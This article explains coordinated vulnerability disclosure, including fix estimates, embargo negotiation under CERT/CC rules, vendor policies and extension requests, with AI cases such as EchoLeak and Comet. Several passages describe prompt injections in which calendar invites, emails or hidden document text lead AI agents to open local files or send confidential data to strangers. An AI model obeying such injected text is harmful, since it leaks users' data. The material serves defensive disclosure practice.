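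Estimates based on a plan tend to omit unforeseen delays, such as an engineer's illness or a component that belongs to another company. The developer can check its estimate against its own records. If it has fixed 20 similar flaws and 16 of them took 35 days or less, an estimate of 35 days would have held 80% of the time. When the records and the plan differ, the records deserve more weight. The developer should count from the day the report arrived, because the researcher counts from then too, and because in several of the published cases much of the delay came before any engineer had begun the fix.

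The developer can then send the researcher two dates, one for a first mitigation and one for the full remedy. In this example, it might switch off automatic forwarding by day 2 and release the tested prompt by day 35. It should also explain what would change the second date, in case it later has to ask for an extension. If it has no date for the full remedy because that requires a new model or a technique nobody has invented, it should say so and give only the first date.

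### Whether every prompt injection needs an embargo

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, thinks developers shouldn't ask for this time when the report is just another successful prompt injection. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* starts from the premise that prompt injection can't be fixed. A developer can block one prompt, but another will turn up, often the same day. Calling the flaw fixed then gives users a false sense of security, when the real problem is that an attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do.

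Bargury describes this as a design choice in which each developer trades safety for power, and says customers need to see vivid demonstrations of what can go wrong before they can judge the trade. The essay compares prompt injections to malware. Researchers who find a new malicious program quickly share its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that everyone can look out for it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury would keep private disclosure for flaws that a developer can fix, and for risky choices in an agent's architecture that the developer may have made unknowingly.

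OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. In August 2026, five months after publishing its Comet findings, Zenity showed at the Black Hat conference that ordinary content could still take over the agents in five well-known AI browsers, including Comet, Notebookcheck reports. The security company Varonis also followed Reprompt, its attack on Copilot, with SearchLeak, which used the same one-click pattern against Copilot's business version, according to The Next Web.

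This doesn't mean every working attack should be made public immediately. The comparison with malware fails for hashes, which let defenders recognize a malicious file without giving anyone the file. The text of a prompt injection is the attack, so anyone who reads it can use it. A hash of that text would be safe to share but nearly useless, because changing one word would defeat it.

A working attack can also take effort to build. Zenity Labs repeatedly tested its calendar invitation on its own accounts, refining it until it worked reliably against many ordinary requests. An attacker would then need to send it to the real target only once. Publishing the finished text would save attackers the work of testing and refining it. Automated tools such as OpenAI's attacking model reduce that saving, but not every attacker has one.

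An attack usually depends on something besides the model's susceptibility to malicious instructions, and the developer can often remove that part. Perplexity could not make Comet immune to malicious invitations, but it could stop the agent from opening local files. GitHub could turn off the images. According to a Zenity Labs announcement, Bargury told reporters in March 2026 that the Comet problem "is not a bug" but an inherent vulnerability. Yet Zenity had reported it privately and waited to publish until it had confirmed a fix. This is consistent with the essay, since the fix changed what the agent could do, but it shows how many prompt injection reports could fall under Bargury's exception.

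Disclosure can also put other companies' users at risk. In March 2026, the security company Forever Security published details of how a malicious browser extension could take over the AI assistant in Chrome, after Google had fixed the flaw. The same idea worked on four other products, and Microsoft didn't fix its Edge browser until July 2, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). That attack needed an extension, not just a malicious web page, but a prompt injection can carry over from one product to another at least as easily.

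A researcher can warn people about the general danger without publishing the attack. In October 2025 Brave published findings on Comet and another browser, and warned that AI browsing was inherently dangerous for now. It withheld an attack on the Opera Neon browser at the maker's request and released the details later. Such warnings seem to do some good. Sahib, who co-wrote Brave's reports, says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. Those recommendations included requiring the user's confirmation before sensitive actions and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. A developer could follow either without seeing a working attack.

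Google applies the same disclosure rules to AI flaws as to other flaws. Brown and Jaycox say that it asks for reasonable notice before any disclosure and pays a reward only if it has had time to fix the flaw, but they add that "we buy bugs, not silence". That seems a fair approach to prompt injections too. The developer can reasonably ask a researcher to hold back a working attack while it makes a fix by a named day, such as removing the agent's access to files. If it plans only to block the reported wording, it has little to offer in return for the researcher's silence, because the next attacker will use different words.

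## Agreeing the first publication date

Once a developer has estimated how long the fix will take, it knows which publication date to ask for. The researcher may already have a different date in mind, and the developer should find out how firm it is before proposing another. A lone researcher may have picked 90 days out of habit. An organization that reports hundreds of flaws usually publishes its terms, and the developer's contact there may have no authority to change them.

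### The deadlines researchers bring

Project Zero gives developers the least room to negotiate. Under the policy Silvanovich announced on November 13, 2026, the team publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Silvanovich doesn't say whether the shorter periods also cover flaws reported before those dates. A developer that receives a report in mid-January 2027 should ask Project Zero whether it has until mid-April or mid-March.

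Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the details, and a developer that was slightly late could have a 14-day grace period. The team has dropped both rules. In an example on its policy page, a developer fixes a flaw on day 47 and the details come out on day 90. Under the old rule they would have come out on day 77, so developers that fix flaws quickly get a little more time before publication until the deadline shortens.

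Slower developers lose more under the new policy. By Project Zero's count in July 2025, 1,927 flaws had been reported since the team introduced the grace period. Developers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Under the new policy, the team would have published those 238 flaws, about 12% of the total, before users had a fix, though some of the developers would presumably have worked faster without a grace period.

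Silvanovich says the team is ending most negotiation mainly because it now finds so many flaws. Settling with each developer whether a flaw is fixed or qualifies for extra time is "quickly becoming unmanageable". With a fixed period, both sides can automate the process. The team is introducing the shorter periods gradually because the companies it consulted objected.

A developer can still ask Project Zero to publish earlier, and the team will agree. Project Zero may also delay publication to prevent harm to users on a huge scale, but it has made only five such exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. Under a policy that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publicly names the developer, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, so customers may start asking questions before the developer has any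 answers.

Other organizations' terms differ widely:

| Who reports the flaw | Default publication date | If attackers are using the flaw | If the developer doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Day 90, then 60, then 30 | Day 7 | No change |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | Day 30 for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or when a patch is out if that is sooner | Day 7 | Aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days |
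| OpenAI | None | May publish | May publish |
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Probably sooner | No change |
| Zero Day Initiative | Day 120 | Day 30 for a critical flaw that an earlier patch failed to fix | May publish after 15 business days |

The terms in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* are less rigid than Project Zero's. Anthropic may allow more time on request if the developer is making progress. It usually accepts the developer's severity rating, so a developer that calls a flaw medium instead of high gets 45 days instead of 30. Project Zero ignores severity ratings, which removes the incentive to underrate a flaw.

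Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes the full technical details, the same delay Project Zero has just abandoned. Silvanovich thinks this delay gives users a false sense of secrecy, now that attackers can exploit patches quickly. The delay may still hinder less capable attackers, but a developer shouldn't count on it for a month of safety.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't commit the company to strict publication timelines. OpenAI usually waits for the developer's consent, but it reserves the right to publish without it in several situations, including when the developer "has not acted with appropriate diligence". The developer can't know how many weeks of delay would count as a lack of diligence, and OpenAI says that nobody may rely on the policy. A developer that receives a report from OpenAI should therefore propose a date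 itself.

CERT/CC calls its 45-day limit "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. That judgment is about how fast developers can work, and it doesn't address Silvanovich's point about how fast attackers can work.

The Zero Day Initiative, a TrendAI program that buys flaws from researchers, gives developers the most time. Its *Disclosure Policy* allows extensions only in rare circumstances. If a developer misses the deadline without a reasonable explanation, the program publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation. When a developer can't or won't patch a flaw, the program also plans to publish a summary of its correspondence with the developer, so developers should write their replies with other readers in mind.

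### What AI companies ask of others and accept themselves

Anthropic allows other developers 30 days for a serious flaw, then aims to publish it with or without their consent. If a developer doesn't respond for 15 days, Anthropic plans to turn to a coordinator. However, its own bounty rules give researchers no publication date and appear to forbid them from contacting a coordinator without the company's consent.

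OpenAI's terms for the two situations look more alike because neither set contains a deadline, but OpenAI has the final say in both. It may publish another company's flaw if it considers the company's response inadequate, but its rules don't give researchers the same right when they find OpenAI's response inadequate. It also generally stays out of other companies' bounty programs, which often have confidentiality terms like its own.

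Google comes closest to treating both sides equally. In its general disclosure policy, which had a 90-day deadline when Project Zero announced its change, Google says it "expects to be held to the same standard" as other developers. Project Zero reports flaws in Google's products through the same channel that outsiders use. From 2028, a researcher could test Google's commitment by giving it a 30-day deadline.

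Differences in report quality are a fair reason to take more time to check a report, but they don't explain why a researcher still has no date once Anthropic has confirmed the flaw. Anthropic says a human researcher generally reviews each of its own reports before it goes out, and that it includes a suggested patch where it can. Developers also receive many reports that are wrong or barely readable, and Silvanovich accepts that they may treat those differently.

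A researcher can propose the same terms that the developer applies when it reports vulnerabilities in other people's software. If Anthropic considers 30 days reasonable for a volunteer who maintains a free software library, it would struggle to call the same period reckless for one of its own products. It could still ask for longer because of a specific difficulty, such as the need to retrain a model.

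### Reaching a date under CERT/CC's rules

Two sides that prefer different dates can waste weeks on offers and refusals, with no agreement in force. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) proposes CERT/CC's solution, a voluntary set of rules for handling disclosure. The embargo rules are easy to apply by email.

Suppose the developer of the desktop app with readable login keys, discussed earlier, receives the report on February 3, 2027. The researcher offers to wait 60 days, but the developer asks for 90 in its published policy.

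The developer may accept the offer, reject it or propose a different date. The embargo starts when the other side accepts a proposal. Either side can later propose a new date, but under CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model*, the existing date remains in force unless the other side accepts the change. The embargo ends on its date, or earlier if, for example, the flaw becomes public. A case can have only one active embargo at a time.

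If the developer rejects the researcher's offer of 60 days and the talks fail, the researcher may publish immediately. CERT/CC therefore advises developers to accept the first offer and then propose the date they want. At worst, the researcher declines and the developer still has the 60 days.

CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* extends this advice to two conflicting proposals, saying that participants "SHOULD accept the shortest one and propose the remainder as revisions". The period in the developer's policy counts as its opening proposal, so the 60-day and 90-day proposals are both open. The embargo therefore runs until April 4, and the researcher may refuse the proposed revision to May 4. If several later dates are proposed, the parties consider them from earliest to latest and stop at the first one that somebody rejects.

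CERT/CC justifies the rule by treating an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. Write 1 for each day on which a party is willing to stay silent and 0 for each day on which it isn't. If the researcher wants four days and the developer wants seven, their preferences are:

- researcher: 1 1 1 1 0 0 0
- developer: 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
- both: 1 1 1 1 0 0 0

The two parties agree on the first four days and disagree only about the rest. In general, when one party wants a longer period than the other, they already agree on the shorter one. Rejecting it would mean giving up those days as well.

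This rule favors whoever names the shorter period, usually the researcher, but the developer gives up little by following it because the researcher could publish without any agreement. Accepting 60 days may also sound like a promise to finish the fix in that time. The developer can avoid that impression by writing, "We accept April 4 as the publication date. We currently expect the fix on April 20, so we propose moving the date to April 21."

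If the developer's policy has a default period and the researcher proposes nothing, the default applies. If neither side proposes an embargo period, there is no embargo. CERT/CC requires every embargo to have a definite end, so an open-ended request for confidentiality, like those from Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't seem to count as a default. Under these rules, both companies should accept whatever date the researcher proposes and then ask for more time. The companies' bounty terms may still bind a researcher who has accepted them.

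A developer that hasn't yet confirmed the flaw can agree to a short embargo, perhaps ten days, and propose a longer one after checking the report.

CERT/CC also says that nobody should propose or accept a new embargo when the flaw or a working exploit is already public, or when there is evidence of attacks. If the fix is ready but not yet released, an embargo should be brief. If the fix is already in place, there should normally be no new embargo, except to let a dependent developer catch up or to finish investigating the cause. After fixing its servers within two days, an AI company would have little basis under these rules for asking the researcher to stay silent for three months.

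### Counting back from Sunday, April 4

Under the 60-day rule, a report received on Wednesday, February 3 would be published on Sunday, April 4, when many of the people who install updates are off work. Google's general policy moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or US public holiday to the next working day, which here would be Monday, April 5. Project Zero's new policy page doesn't include that rule, so a developer can't assume it applies.

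This will happen often, because sixty days is eight weeks and four days, so every report that arrives on a Tuesday or Wednesday falls due on a weekend. Project Zero once planned to avoid the problem by using periods of 84 and 28 days, which divide evenly into weeks, according to Security Affairs' *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*.

The developer should ask for Monday but plan for Sunday. Users have to install the corrected app, so the developer wants it out well before the details. Suppose its records show that most users update within 12 days. Counting back from April 4 gives a release date of March 23, and the earlier steps follow from that:

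| Day | Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tuesday, February 23 | Request a CVE ID, allowing four weeks |
| 33 | Monday, March 8 | Give the researcher a corrected version for a three-day retest |
| 34 | Tuesday, March 9 | Send the researcher the draft advisory |
| 36 | Thursday, March 11 | Start repairs if the retest failed |
| 42 | Wednesday, March 17 | Begin a second three-day retest if necessary |
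| 48 | Tuesday, March 23 | Release the app and the advisory |
| 60 | Sunday, April 4 | The researcher may publish the details |

CERT/CC typically sends the draft advisory to the developer and the researcher one to two weeks before publication (*An Overview of the Coordination Process*), so the two weeks for comments here are at the generous end of its practice. The release date also avoids the Easter weekend, which begins on March 26.

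The engineers have 33 of the 60 days to reproduce the flaw and prepare the first corrected version. The other 27 are for testing, repairs and giving users time to install the update. With a 30-day deadline, the same plan would leave the engineers three days. From 2028, a developer that receives a report from Project Zero will have to shorten these later stages too, for example by making the app update itself overnight or by having the researcher test each part of the fix as the engineers finish it. It may also have to skip a second retest.

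If the developer can't have even the first corrected version ready by March 8, it knows this in February and can say so then. It may be able to disable the feature that stores the keys while it works on the full fix.

### What to put in writing

An email is enough. The developer might send this one:

> We will both keep the details of this flaw private until Monday, April 5, 2027, at 15:00 UTC. You may publish them then, whether or not we have released a fix. Until then, you may share them with your co-author and CERT/CC, and we may share them with the staff working on the fix and with the company that hosts our login service. We plan to release the fix and a short advisory on March 23. The agreement will continue after that release, and neither of us will publish steps for reproducing the flaw before April 5. The agreement ends early if someone else publishes the details or a working attack,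 or if either of us finds evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Whoever learns of this first will tell the other immediately. Either of us may propose another date, but the date will change only if we both accept the new one in writing.

The email gives a date instead of a number of days because people count days differently. A report sent from California at 6 p.m. on February 2 arrives on February 3 in UTC, the international reference time. One side might also count from the report and the other from the acknowledgement.

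The hour matters too, because the date depends on the time zone. At 15:00 UTC on April 5, it is 8 a.m. in California, 4 p.m. in London and midnight in Tokyo, where April 6 is just beginning. Openwall, an open-source security project, records the date and time when embargoes end. An embargo for the remote login software OpenSSH ended on March 12, 2026 at 18:00 UTC, and the public notice followed within four minutes. For the cloud software OpenStack Glance, the notice came about 21 minutes after the agreed time.

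The list of recipients prevents innocent leaks. A researcher might think it harmless to show the flaw to a colleague at another company, and a developer might forward the report to a large customer. Both sides should also agree which AI services may process the report, since these could leak details too.

The paragraph about the advisory deals with a problem in CERT/CC's rules. Under them, an embargo ends as soon as information about the flaw becomes public, so the developer's own advisory could be read as freeing the researcher to publish everything on March 23. The rules cover only when people may publish, so the two sides have to agree between themselves on what may be published.

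CERT/CC's rules are less strict about other events that can end an embargo. According to *Early Termination*, an embargo should end if there is evidence of attacks or evidence that attackers have exploit code. It *may* end if attackers merely seem to know the technical details. The parties can decide how much evidence they need. For an AI service, sufficient evidence might be a log entry showing the attack from an account that doesn't belong to the researcher.

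The agreement shouldn't require payment or impose penalties, because those terms would make it more like a non-disclosure agreement. Both sides could put the date in a shared calendar, and Householder describes how to make embargo proposals and counterproposals as calendar invitations.

### Flaws shared by several developers

A prompt injection that works on one company's browsing agent may also work on its competitors'. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends telling every known developer of an affected product, but starting with a small group. The researcher and the first developer agree on a date, then offer it to the next developer without describing the vulnerability. That developer receives the report only after accepting the date, and may then propose a later date.

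Project Zero is much more reluctant to share its reports. It reports to the developer responsible for the fix, by default does not tell other affected organizations, and asks developers not to pass its reports on unnecessarily. In its experience, wider sharing led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It hopes its public list of pending reports will help downstream developers, such as a company whose product includes somebody else's software, know whom to ask.

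Each approach suits a different kind of flaw. If one company's code is at fault, that company can fix it and the others mostly have to wait. If several companies have made the same mistake in separate products, as often happens with AI agents, each needs the details to protect its own users. For example, users of Microsoft's Edge were still exposed when the hijack of Chrome's AI assistant became public.

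The date that the first participants agreed stays in force until the group accepts another. Some developers have a policy of publishing quickly, so the group has to decide when to tell them about the vulnerability. In CERT/CC's example, an embargo has three weeks left and a newcomer's policy is to publish within seven days, so the others wait two weeks before telling it. This keeps the vulnerability secret, but leaves the newcomer's engineers only one week to protect their users. The group would do better to ask first whether the newcomer would accept the longer embargo, and CERT/CC also allows this.

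Sometimes two researchers report what turns out to be the same flaw to different companies, and each report has its own agreed publication date. Under CERT/CC's *Case Splitting and Merging*, the parties should negotiate a new date. If they can't agree on one, the earlier of the original dates applies. A deadlocked group can appoint one member to decide or call in a coordinator. If a developer asks CERT/CC to coordinate, CERT/CC may share the details with outside experts, critical infrastructure operators and even developers whose products aren't vulnerable.

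jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) collects cases in which such arrangements failed. In 2023, the firmware company Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on a group of flaws called LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date, apparently by mistake. In May 2026, an embargo on Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux kernel, broke five days early. A security expert had linked to a change in the kernel's public code, and another researcher worked out from it what the flaw was, built an exploit and published it without knowing about the embargo.

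The blog argues that embargoes fail more often as more developers join, and arithmetic supports this. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw, the chance of a leak is about 4% with two developers and 33% with twenty. The title overstates this, though. People write about broken embargoes much more than successful ones, and the OpenSSH and Glance embargoes lasted one and two weeks without trouble. These examples suggest keeping a shared embargo short, but they don't show that it's useless.

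A developer whose fix is ready before the agreed date should ask whether outsiders can see it. For open-source code, and for most software that people install, releasing the fix is nearly the same as publishing the flaw, so the developer should normally hold it until that date or ask the group to bring the date forward. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers should not leave the service vulnerable because of an embargo, which restricts publication. It can often apply the fix immediately and delay only the advisory, which protects its users and reveals much less to everyone else.

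CERT/CC allows an embargo to end early once enough developers are ready, even if others aren't. It has no formula for how many are enough, but suggests considering their market share, who depends on whose fix, and any danger to public safety. If three developers with 90% of the users are ready and the fourth needs another two months, waiting leaves most users exposed to anyone who rediscovers the flaw. The fourth should at least get a few days' warning so it can disable the affected feature.

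The group can also split the case and give the slower developers a later date. It might do this when a flaw affects both hosted AI models and models whose weights people have downloaded, since the hosts can act much sooner. CERT/CC often prefers to keep such cases together because the first advisory may reveal the flaw in the other models. If the group does split the case, the first advisory should describe the hosted services without identifying the shared weakness, and the participants should check that an outsider couldn't easily guess it.

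## Asking for an extension

A developer that can't finish in time has to ask the researcher to extend the disclosure deadline. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an embargo is a courtesy to the developer unless there is a binding agreement, and the researcher's own policy may take priority over the developer's wish for more time.

### What researchers' policies require

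Several organizations that report flaws publish their conditions for an extension. Mindgard, which looks for flaws in AI systems, does so in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. CUJO AI, which studies internet-connected devices, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, also publish theirs. OpenSSF follows a model policy that any researcher may copy.

| Whose terms | What the developer has to show | Extra time |
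|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engagement and progress toward a fix | 14 days |
| Mindgard | Meaningful progress, such as a patch ready to test or a rollout plan | Generally up to 30 days, renewable |
| OpenSSF | A fix scheduled for a specific day | Up to 14 days |
| CUJO AI | An active response and a patch scheduled for a specific day | 30 or 60 days, once |
| CERT/CC (advice to researchers) | Cooperation and a reasonable explanation | No set length |
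| Project Zero, until November 2026 | A commitment to ship a fix within the extra time | 14 days |
| Project Zero now | Nothing that a developer can normally offer | None, with very rare exceptions |

Most of these policies in effect require the developer to show evidence of work it has already done and to name a date in the near future. Anthropic doesn't explicitly ask for a date, but a developer can hardly use a 14-day extension without one. Even a developer that meets both conditions may not get an extension, because Anthropic and Mindgard say only that they *may* grant one.

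Some of the policies also contradict themselves. CUJO AI's summary allows 30 extra days, but its detailed rules allow 60. Mindgard gives its normal deadline as 90 days in one place and 30 in another. A developer that receives a report from either company should ask on the first day which number applies.

Of these policies, only Mindgard's has terms specifically for AI. When a developer asks for an extension, Mindgard considers that some flaws require retraining the model, which takes a long time. To qualify, the developer has to protect users in the meantime, for example with filters.

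Project Zero introduced its 14-day extension for cases such as a monthly patch release due two days after the deadline. While the extension was available, developers who missed the 90-day deadline fixed about four in five of the late flaws within the next 14 days. This could mean that most late fixes are nearly ready, which is a good argument for short extensions, or that developers had learned to treat 90 days as 104. We can't tell which from the totals, and a researcher who always grants two weeks should expect some developers to plan on them.

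Project Zero has rarely granted much longer exceptions. Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for 216 days, and four flaws in Exynos phone modems stayed secret for 136 to 174 days. Few AI flaws are likely to qualify. A developer running late on a Project Zero report should spend its time on emergency protection for users instead of requesting an exception.

### What to put in the request

The request should open with the exact new date, including the hour and time zone. Without a date, the researcher can't tell whether the developer wants two weeks or a year, and a researcher who follows OpenSSF's policy has no date to agree to.

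The request then lists the finished steps, with evidence such as a test result or a version to try, because by then the researcher may doubt that anyone has been working on the flaw.

For the remaining steps, the developer should explain who is waiting for whom. If the fix needs a component from a supplier, the researcher can then see why adding engineers wouldn't speed it up. A researcher or coordinator who knows the supplier may also help by writing to it.

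The cause of the delay matters mainly because it may cause another one. If a supplier was late the first time and the new estimate relies on the same supplier, the developer needs a reason to think the new estimate is better. If the developer lost two weeks through its own disorganization, it should admit this, since the researcher has probably noticed.

The researcher is also deciding whether staying silent will harm users, so the developer should describe the protection already in place and say who doesn't have it. "Our customers are protected" is a poor argument for an extension, because if it's true, the flaw no longer needs to be secret.

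Two or three dated milestones let the researcher check progress on the plan before the last day. The developer can also invite the researcher to test the fix. CISA and its partners recommend sharing fixes with the researcher to check that they work. Mindgard may not count a mitigation as complete if simple prompt changes get around it, so the developer should find out whether they do before the deadline.

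Last, the developer should say what it will accept if it is late again, such as "You may publish on July 30 whether or not we have finished." The developer gives up very little by saying this, because the researcher could publish then anyway, and the researcher learns that the developer won't treat publication as a betrayal.

### When to ask

A developer that already considers the deadline too short should argue for more time when the two sides first discuss the embargo, as OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends. If the problem appears later, the developer should ask as soon as it expects to miss the deadline, even if it can't yet provide every detail.

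The researcher may have booked a talk or promised a journalist a date, and may need a colleague's permission to change it. At Mindgard, the executive team has to approve every disclosure, so the developer's contact there may be unable to answer an extension request overnight.

Asking early also leaves time to deal with a refusal. A developer refused with 17 days left can borrow engineers, switch off a feature or warn users, but one refused with a day left can do little except plead. The researcher may also suspect that the developer waited so that a refusal would look reckless.

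A request can also come too early. On day 5 a developer has little progress to show, and Anthropic's 14-day extension is for developers who are making progress "as the disclosure deadline approaches". OpenSSF thinks most researchers will happily give some extra time to a developer that keeps in touch, shows evidence of effort and has a good reason, but a developer can't establish any of that in its first week.

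### An invented example

In this invented case, a company sells an AI agent that files and sends business documents. On Tuesday, June 1, 2027, a researcher reports that hidden text in a document can make the agent email a customer's confidential files to a stranger. The researcher will publish after 45 days, on Friday, July 16.

About 92% of the customers use a version of the agent that runs on the company's servers. The rest use a desktop version, which opens files through a connector made by a supplier. On June 24 the supplier reports that its corrected connector breaks file search. The company tells the researcher the next day and gets a new delivery date from the supplier on June 28. On June 29, it asks for 14 more days and attaches this plan:

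| Date in 2027 | Step | Who does it | Status on June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Reproduce the flaw | Company | Done |
| June 9 | Stop the server version from sending files outside the customer's organization | Company | Done |
| June 25 | Build an approval step for outgoing files | Company | Done |
| July 7 | Deliver a corrected connector | Supplier | Confirmed in writing |
| July 12 | Provide a complete test version | Company | Waiting for the connector |
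| July 14 | Report the test result | Researcher | Needs the researcher's agreement |
| July 21 | Finish repairs and a second test, if the first test fails | Both | Time in reserve |
| July 27 | Finish releasing the fix and publish the advisory | Company | Release takes six days |
| July 30 | Publish the details | Researcher | Proposed new date |

If the fix passes its first test, the release can run from July 15 to July 20, which is four days late. If it fails, the release ends on July 27. The company thinks the two results are about equally likely, so with a 7-day extension it would have about an even chance of having to ask again. The last three days are for desktop customers to install the update.

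The covering letter can be short:

> We won't have a complete fix by July 16. We would like to move publication by 14 days, to Friday, July 30, at 15:00 UTC. Since June 9, the server version has been unable to send files outside a customer's organization, which protects about 92% of customers. Desktop customers are still exposed unless they turn off sending. We have found no attack like yours in our server logs since March 1, but we can't see what happens on desktops. We finished the new approval step on June 25. The desktop version also needs a connector from our supplier, whose first attempt broke file search. We should have involved the supplier a week earlier. The supplier has now tested a second version and will deliver it on July 7. We will send you a complete test version on July 12. Could you try your attack and any variants, and send us the result by July 14? We have kept a week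 for repairs. The attached plan gives every step, and we will write each Tuesday and whenever a date changes. You may publish on July 30 even if we haven't finished. If the fix won't be ready by then, we will tell desktop customers on July 28 to turn off sending. We have already paid your reward, and it doesn't depend on your answer. If you can, please reply by July 2.

Now suppose that the company had written this instead, on July 15:

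> Thank you for your patience. Our teams are working on a comprehensive solution, but the problem is more complex than we expected and we need more time. We ask that you keep this confidential until we confirm that it has been resolved. We look forward to processing your reward once the case is closed.

A company that had done nothing since June could send the second letter unchanged. The researcher learns nothing about the fix and has no date to accept. Agreeing would mean promising to stay silent for as long as the company liked. Worse, the last sentence hints that the researcher might lose the reward by refusing.

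### How the researcher may reply

If the researcher agrees to July 30, the company should confirm the date in writing and tell everyone else who is keeping the secret, including the supplier.

A careful researcher might notice that the release could finish on July 20, and offer July 23. The company should accept and propose that the date move to July 30 only if the fix fails its test on July 14. That way, the researcher waits the second week only if the test shows that the company needs it.

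The researcher may instead agree on condition that the company warns desktop customers immediately. This is harder to answer because the warning would protect those who follow it, but attackers would also learn from it which feature to examine. If the company can remotely turn off sending on desktops, it should, though the researcher may well ask why it didn't do so in June. Otherwise the warning is probably worth giving, because turning off one setting removes the risk and only 8% of customers need to do it.

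The researcher might also object that two more weeks give attackers more time to find the flaw. The earlier estimates of exposure support this objection, but here only desktop customers face the added risk, and publishing on July 16 would expose them to many more attackers. The company can make that argument once, politely, and then leave the decision to the researcher.

If the researcher doesn't reply, the July 16 date still stands. The company should try once more through another channel and prepare for publication that day.

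### Publishing in stages

A researcher who won't stay silent for another two weeks may still agree to hold something back. In the example, the two sides could publish in four steps:

1. On July 16, the company tells desktop customers to turn off sending and says that a fix is coming, without describing the attack.
2. On July 27, the company finishes releasing the fix and publishes its advisory.
3. On July 30, the researcher explains how the attack works.
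4. On August 13, the researcher publishes the exact text of the malicious document.

The first step is a notice without technical detail. OpenSSF supports warning users even when no fix exists, and recommends documenting any workaround. If part of the fix is ready, the developer can also release it, provided it blocks the attack at some stage. The developer must clearly say that the fix is incomplete, because users who think they are fully protected may turn the dangerous feature back on.

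It's less certain how much the last step helps. OpenSSF thinks that withholding exploit details gains a few days at most, because attackers can usually work out the attack from the flaw or the fix. Project Zero also publishes demonstration code, but on the grounds that attackers would almost always need to do substantial further work before they could use it against anyone.

Both arguments are about conventional software. With a prompt injection, the text is the attack, so withholding it should do more good than withholding Project Zero's typical code. An attacker who reads the July 30 explanation could still have an AI tool write a new version. Two weeks therefore seems a sensible limit for the delay, and the developer shouldn't count on being protected for that long.

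Without a working demonstration, the researcher's talk is less convincing. The developer can partly make up for this compromise by publicly confirming that the flaw is real and that the researcher found it. For a talk on July 20, for example, the developer could let the researcher quote its confirmation on a slide.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the AI security startup Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker's email draw data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date Microsoft's first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft's advisory and Aim's research both came out on June 11. Aim had kept the flaw secret for 131 to 161 days, depending on when in January it sent the report. A 90-day deadline would have expired no later than May 1.

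According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, attributed the delay to the flaw being so new that it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and teach them about it. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered additional security issues in May. Gruss called the total time "on the (very) high side". Aim decided to wait for the complete fix.

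In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the flaw responsibly. The company said it had dealt with the problem before customers were affected and was adding further defences. Microsoft didn't explain why the work took so long, so the only public explanation comes from the researchers.

Aim probably protected Copilot's users by waiting to publish. If it had published after 90 days, Microsoft would have had at most a partial fix. When the flaw became public, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it, although this is reassuring only in hindsight.

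The wait may have harmed users of other companies' products. Gruss feared that the same kind of attack would work on those companies' agents, and Aim hoped its research would make the companies "wake up". They did not get that warning until June. Aim could perhaps have warned some of them privately, but this would have increased the risk of a leak.

Reddy and Gujral's timeline contains no agreed deadline and no request for an extension, so Aim may simply have waited. Under Mindgard's terms, with a 90-day deadline, the same delay would have required two or three 30-day extensions. Microsoft could have made a good case for the first by pointing to the April repairs, and for the second by pointing to the newly discovered issues. It would have found it harder to defend the time it spent finding the right teams. A large company can shorten that search by deciding in advance who handles flaws in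 its AI products.

### Second requests and refusals

On July 21, 2020, Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero reported a flaw in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks for programmers. In early October, GitHub published an advisory and began to retire the vulnerable commands. On October 16, two days before the deadline, it accepted a 14-day extension from Project Zero to disable them completely, which moved the deadline to November 2.

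According to Neowin, GitHub then went silent from October 28. On November 1 it asked for another 48 hours to notify more customers and settle on a "hard date" for the fix. Project Zero published the details 104 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses Details of GitHub Actions Vulnerability* adds that GitHub rated the severity moderate, while Project Zero rated it high.

There were reasons to refuse GitHub two more days after 104, though it may seem petty. GitHub was offering only to set a date for a fix in that time, so it would presumably have needed a third extension. It had also known about the November 2 deadline for over two weeks but asked only a day before it. GitHub now tells people who report flaws to open-source projects that they may publish if the maintainers ask them to wait too long.

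Zenity's dealings with Perplexity over Comet, described earlier, went better. When Zenity allowed 30 more days, Perplexity had already released a patch and Zenity's own test had shown exactly what was missing from it.

The policies differ on how many extensions they allow. CUJO AI allows one postponement. Under OpenSSF's policy, a developer that misses the deadline after a 14-day extension gets more time only in extreme circumstances, such as an earthquake in the maintainers' country. Mindgard will renew an extension if progress continues.

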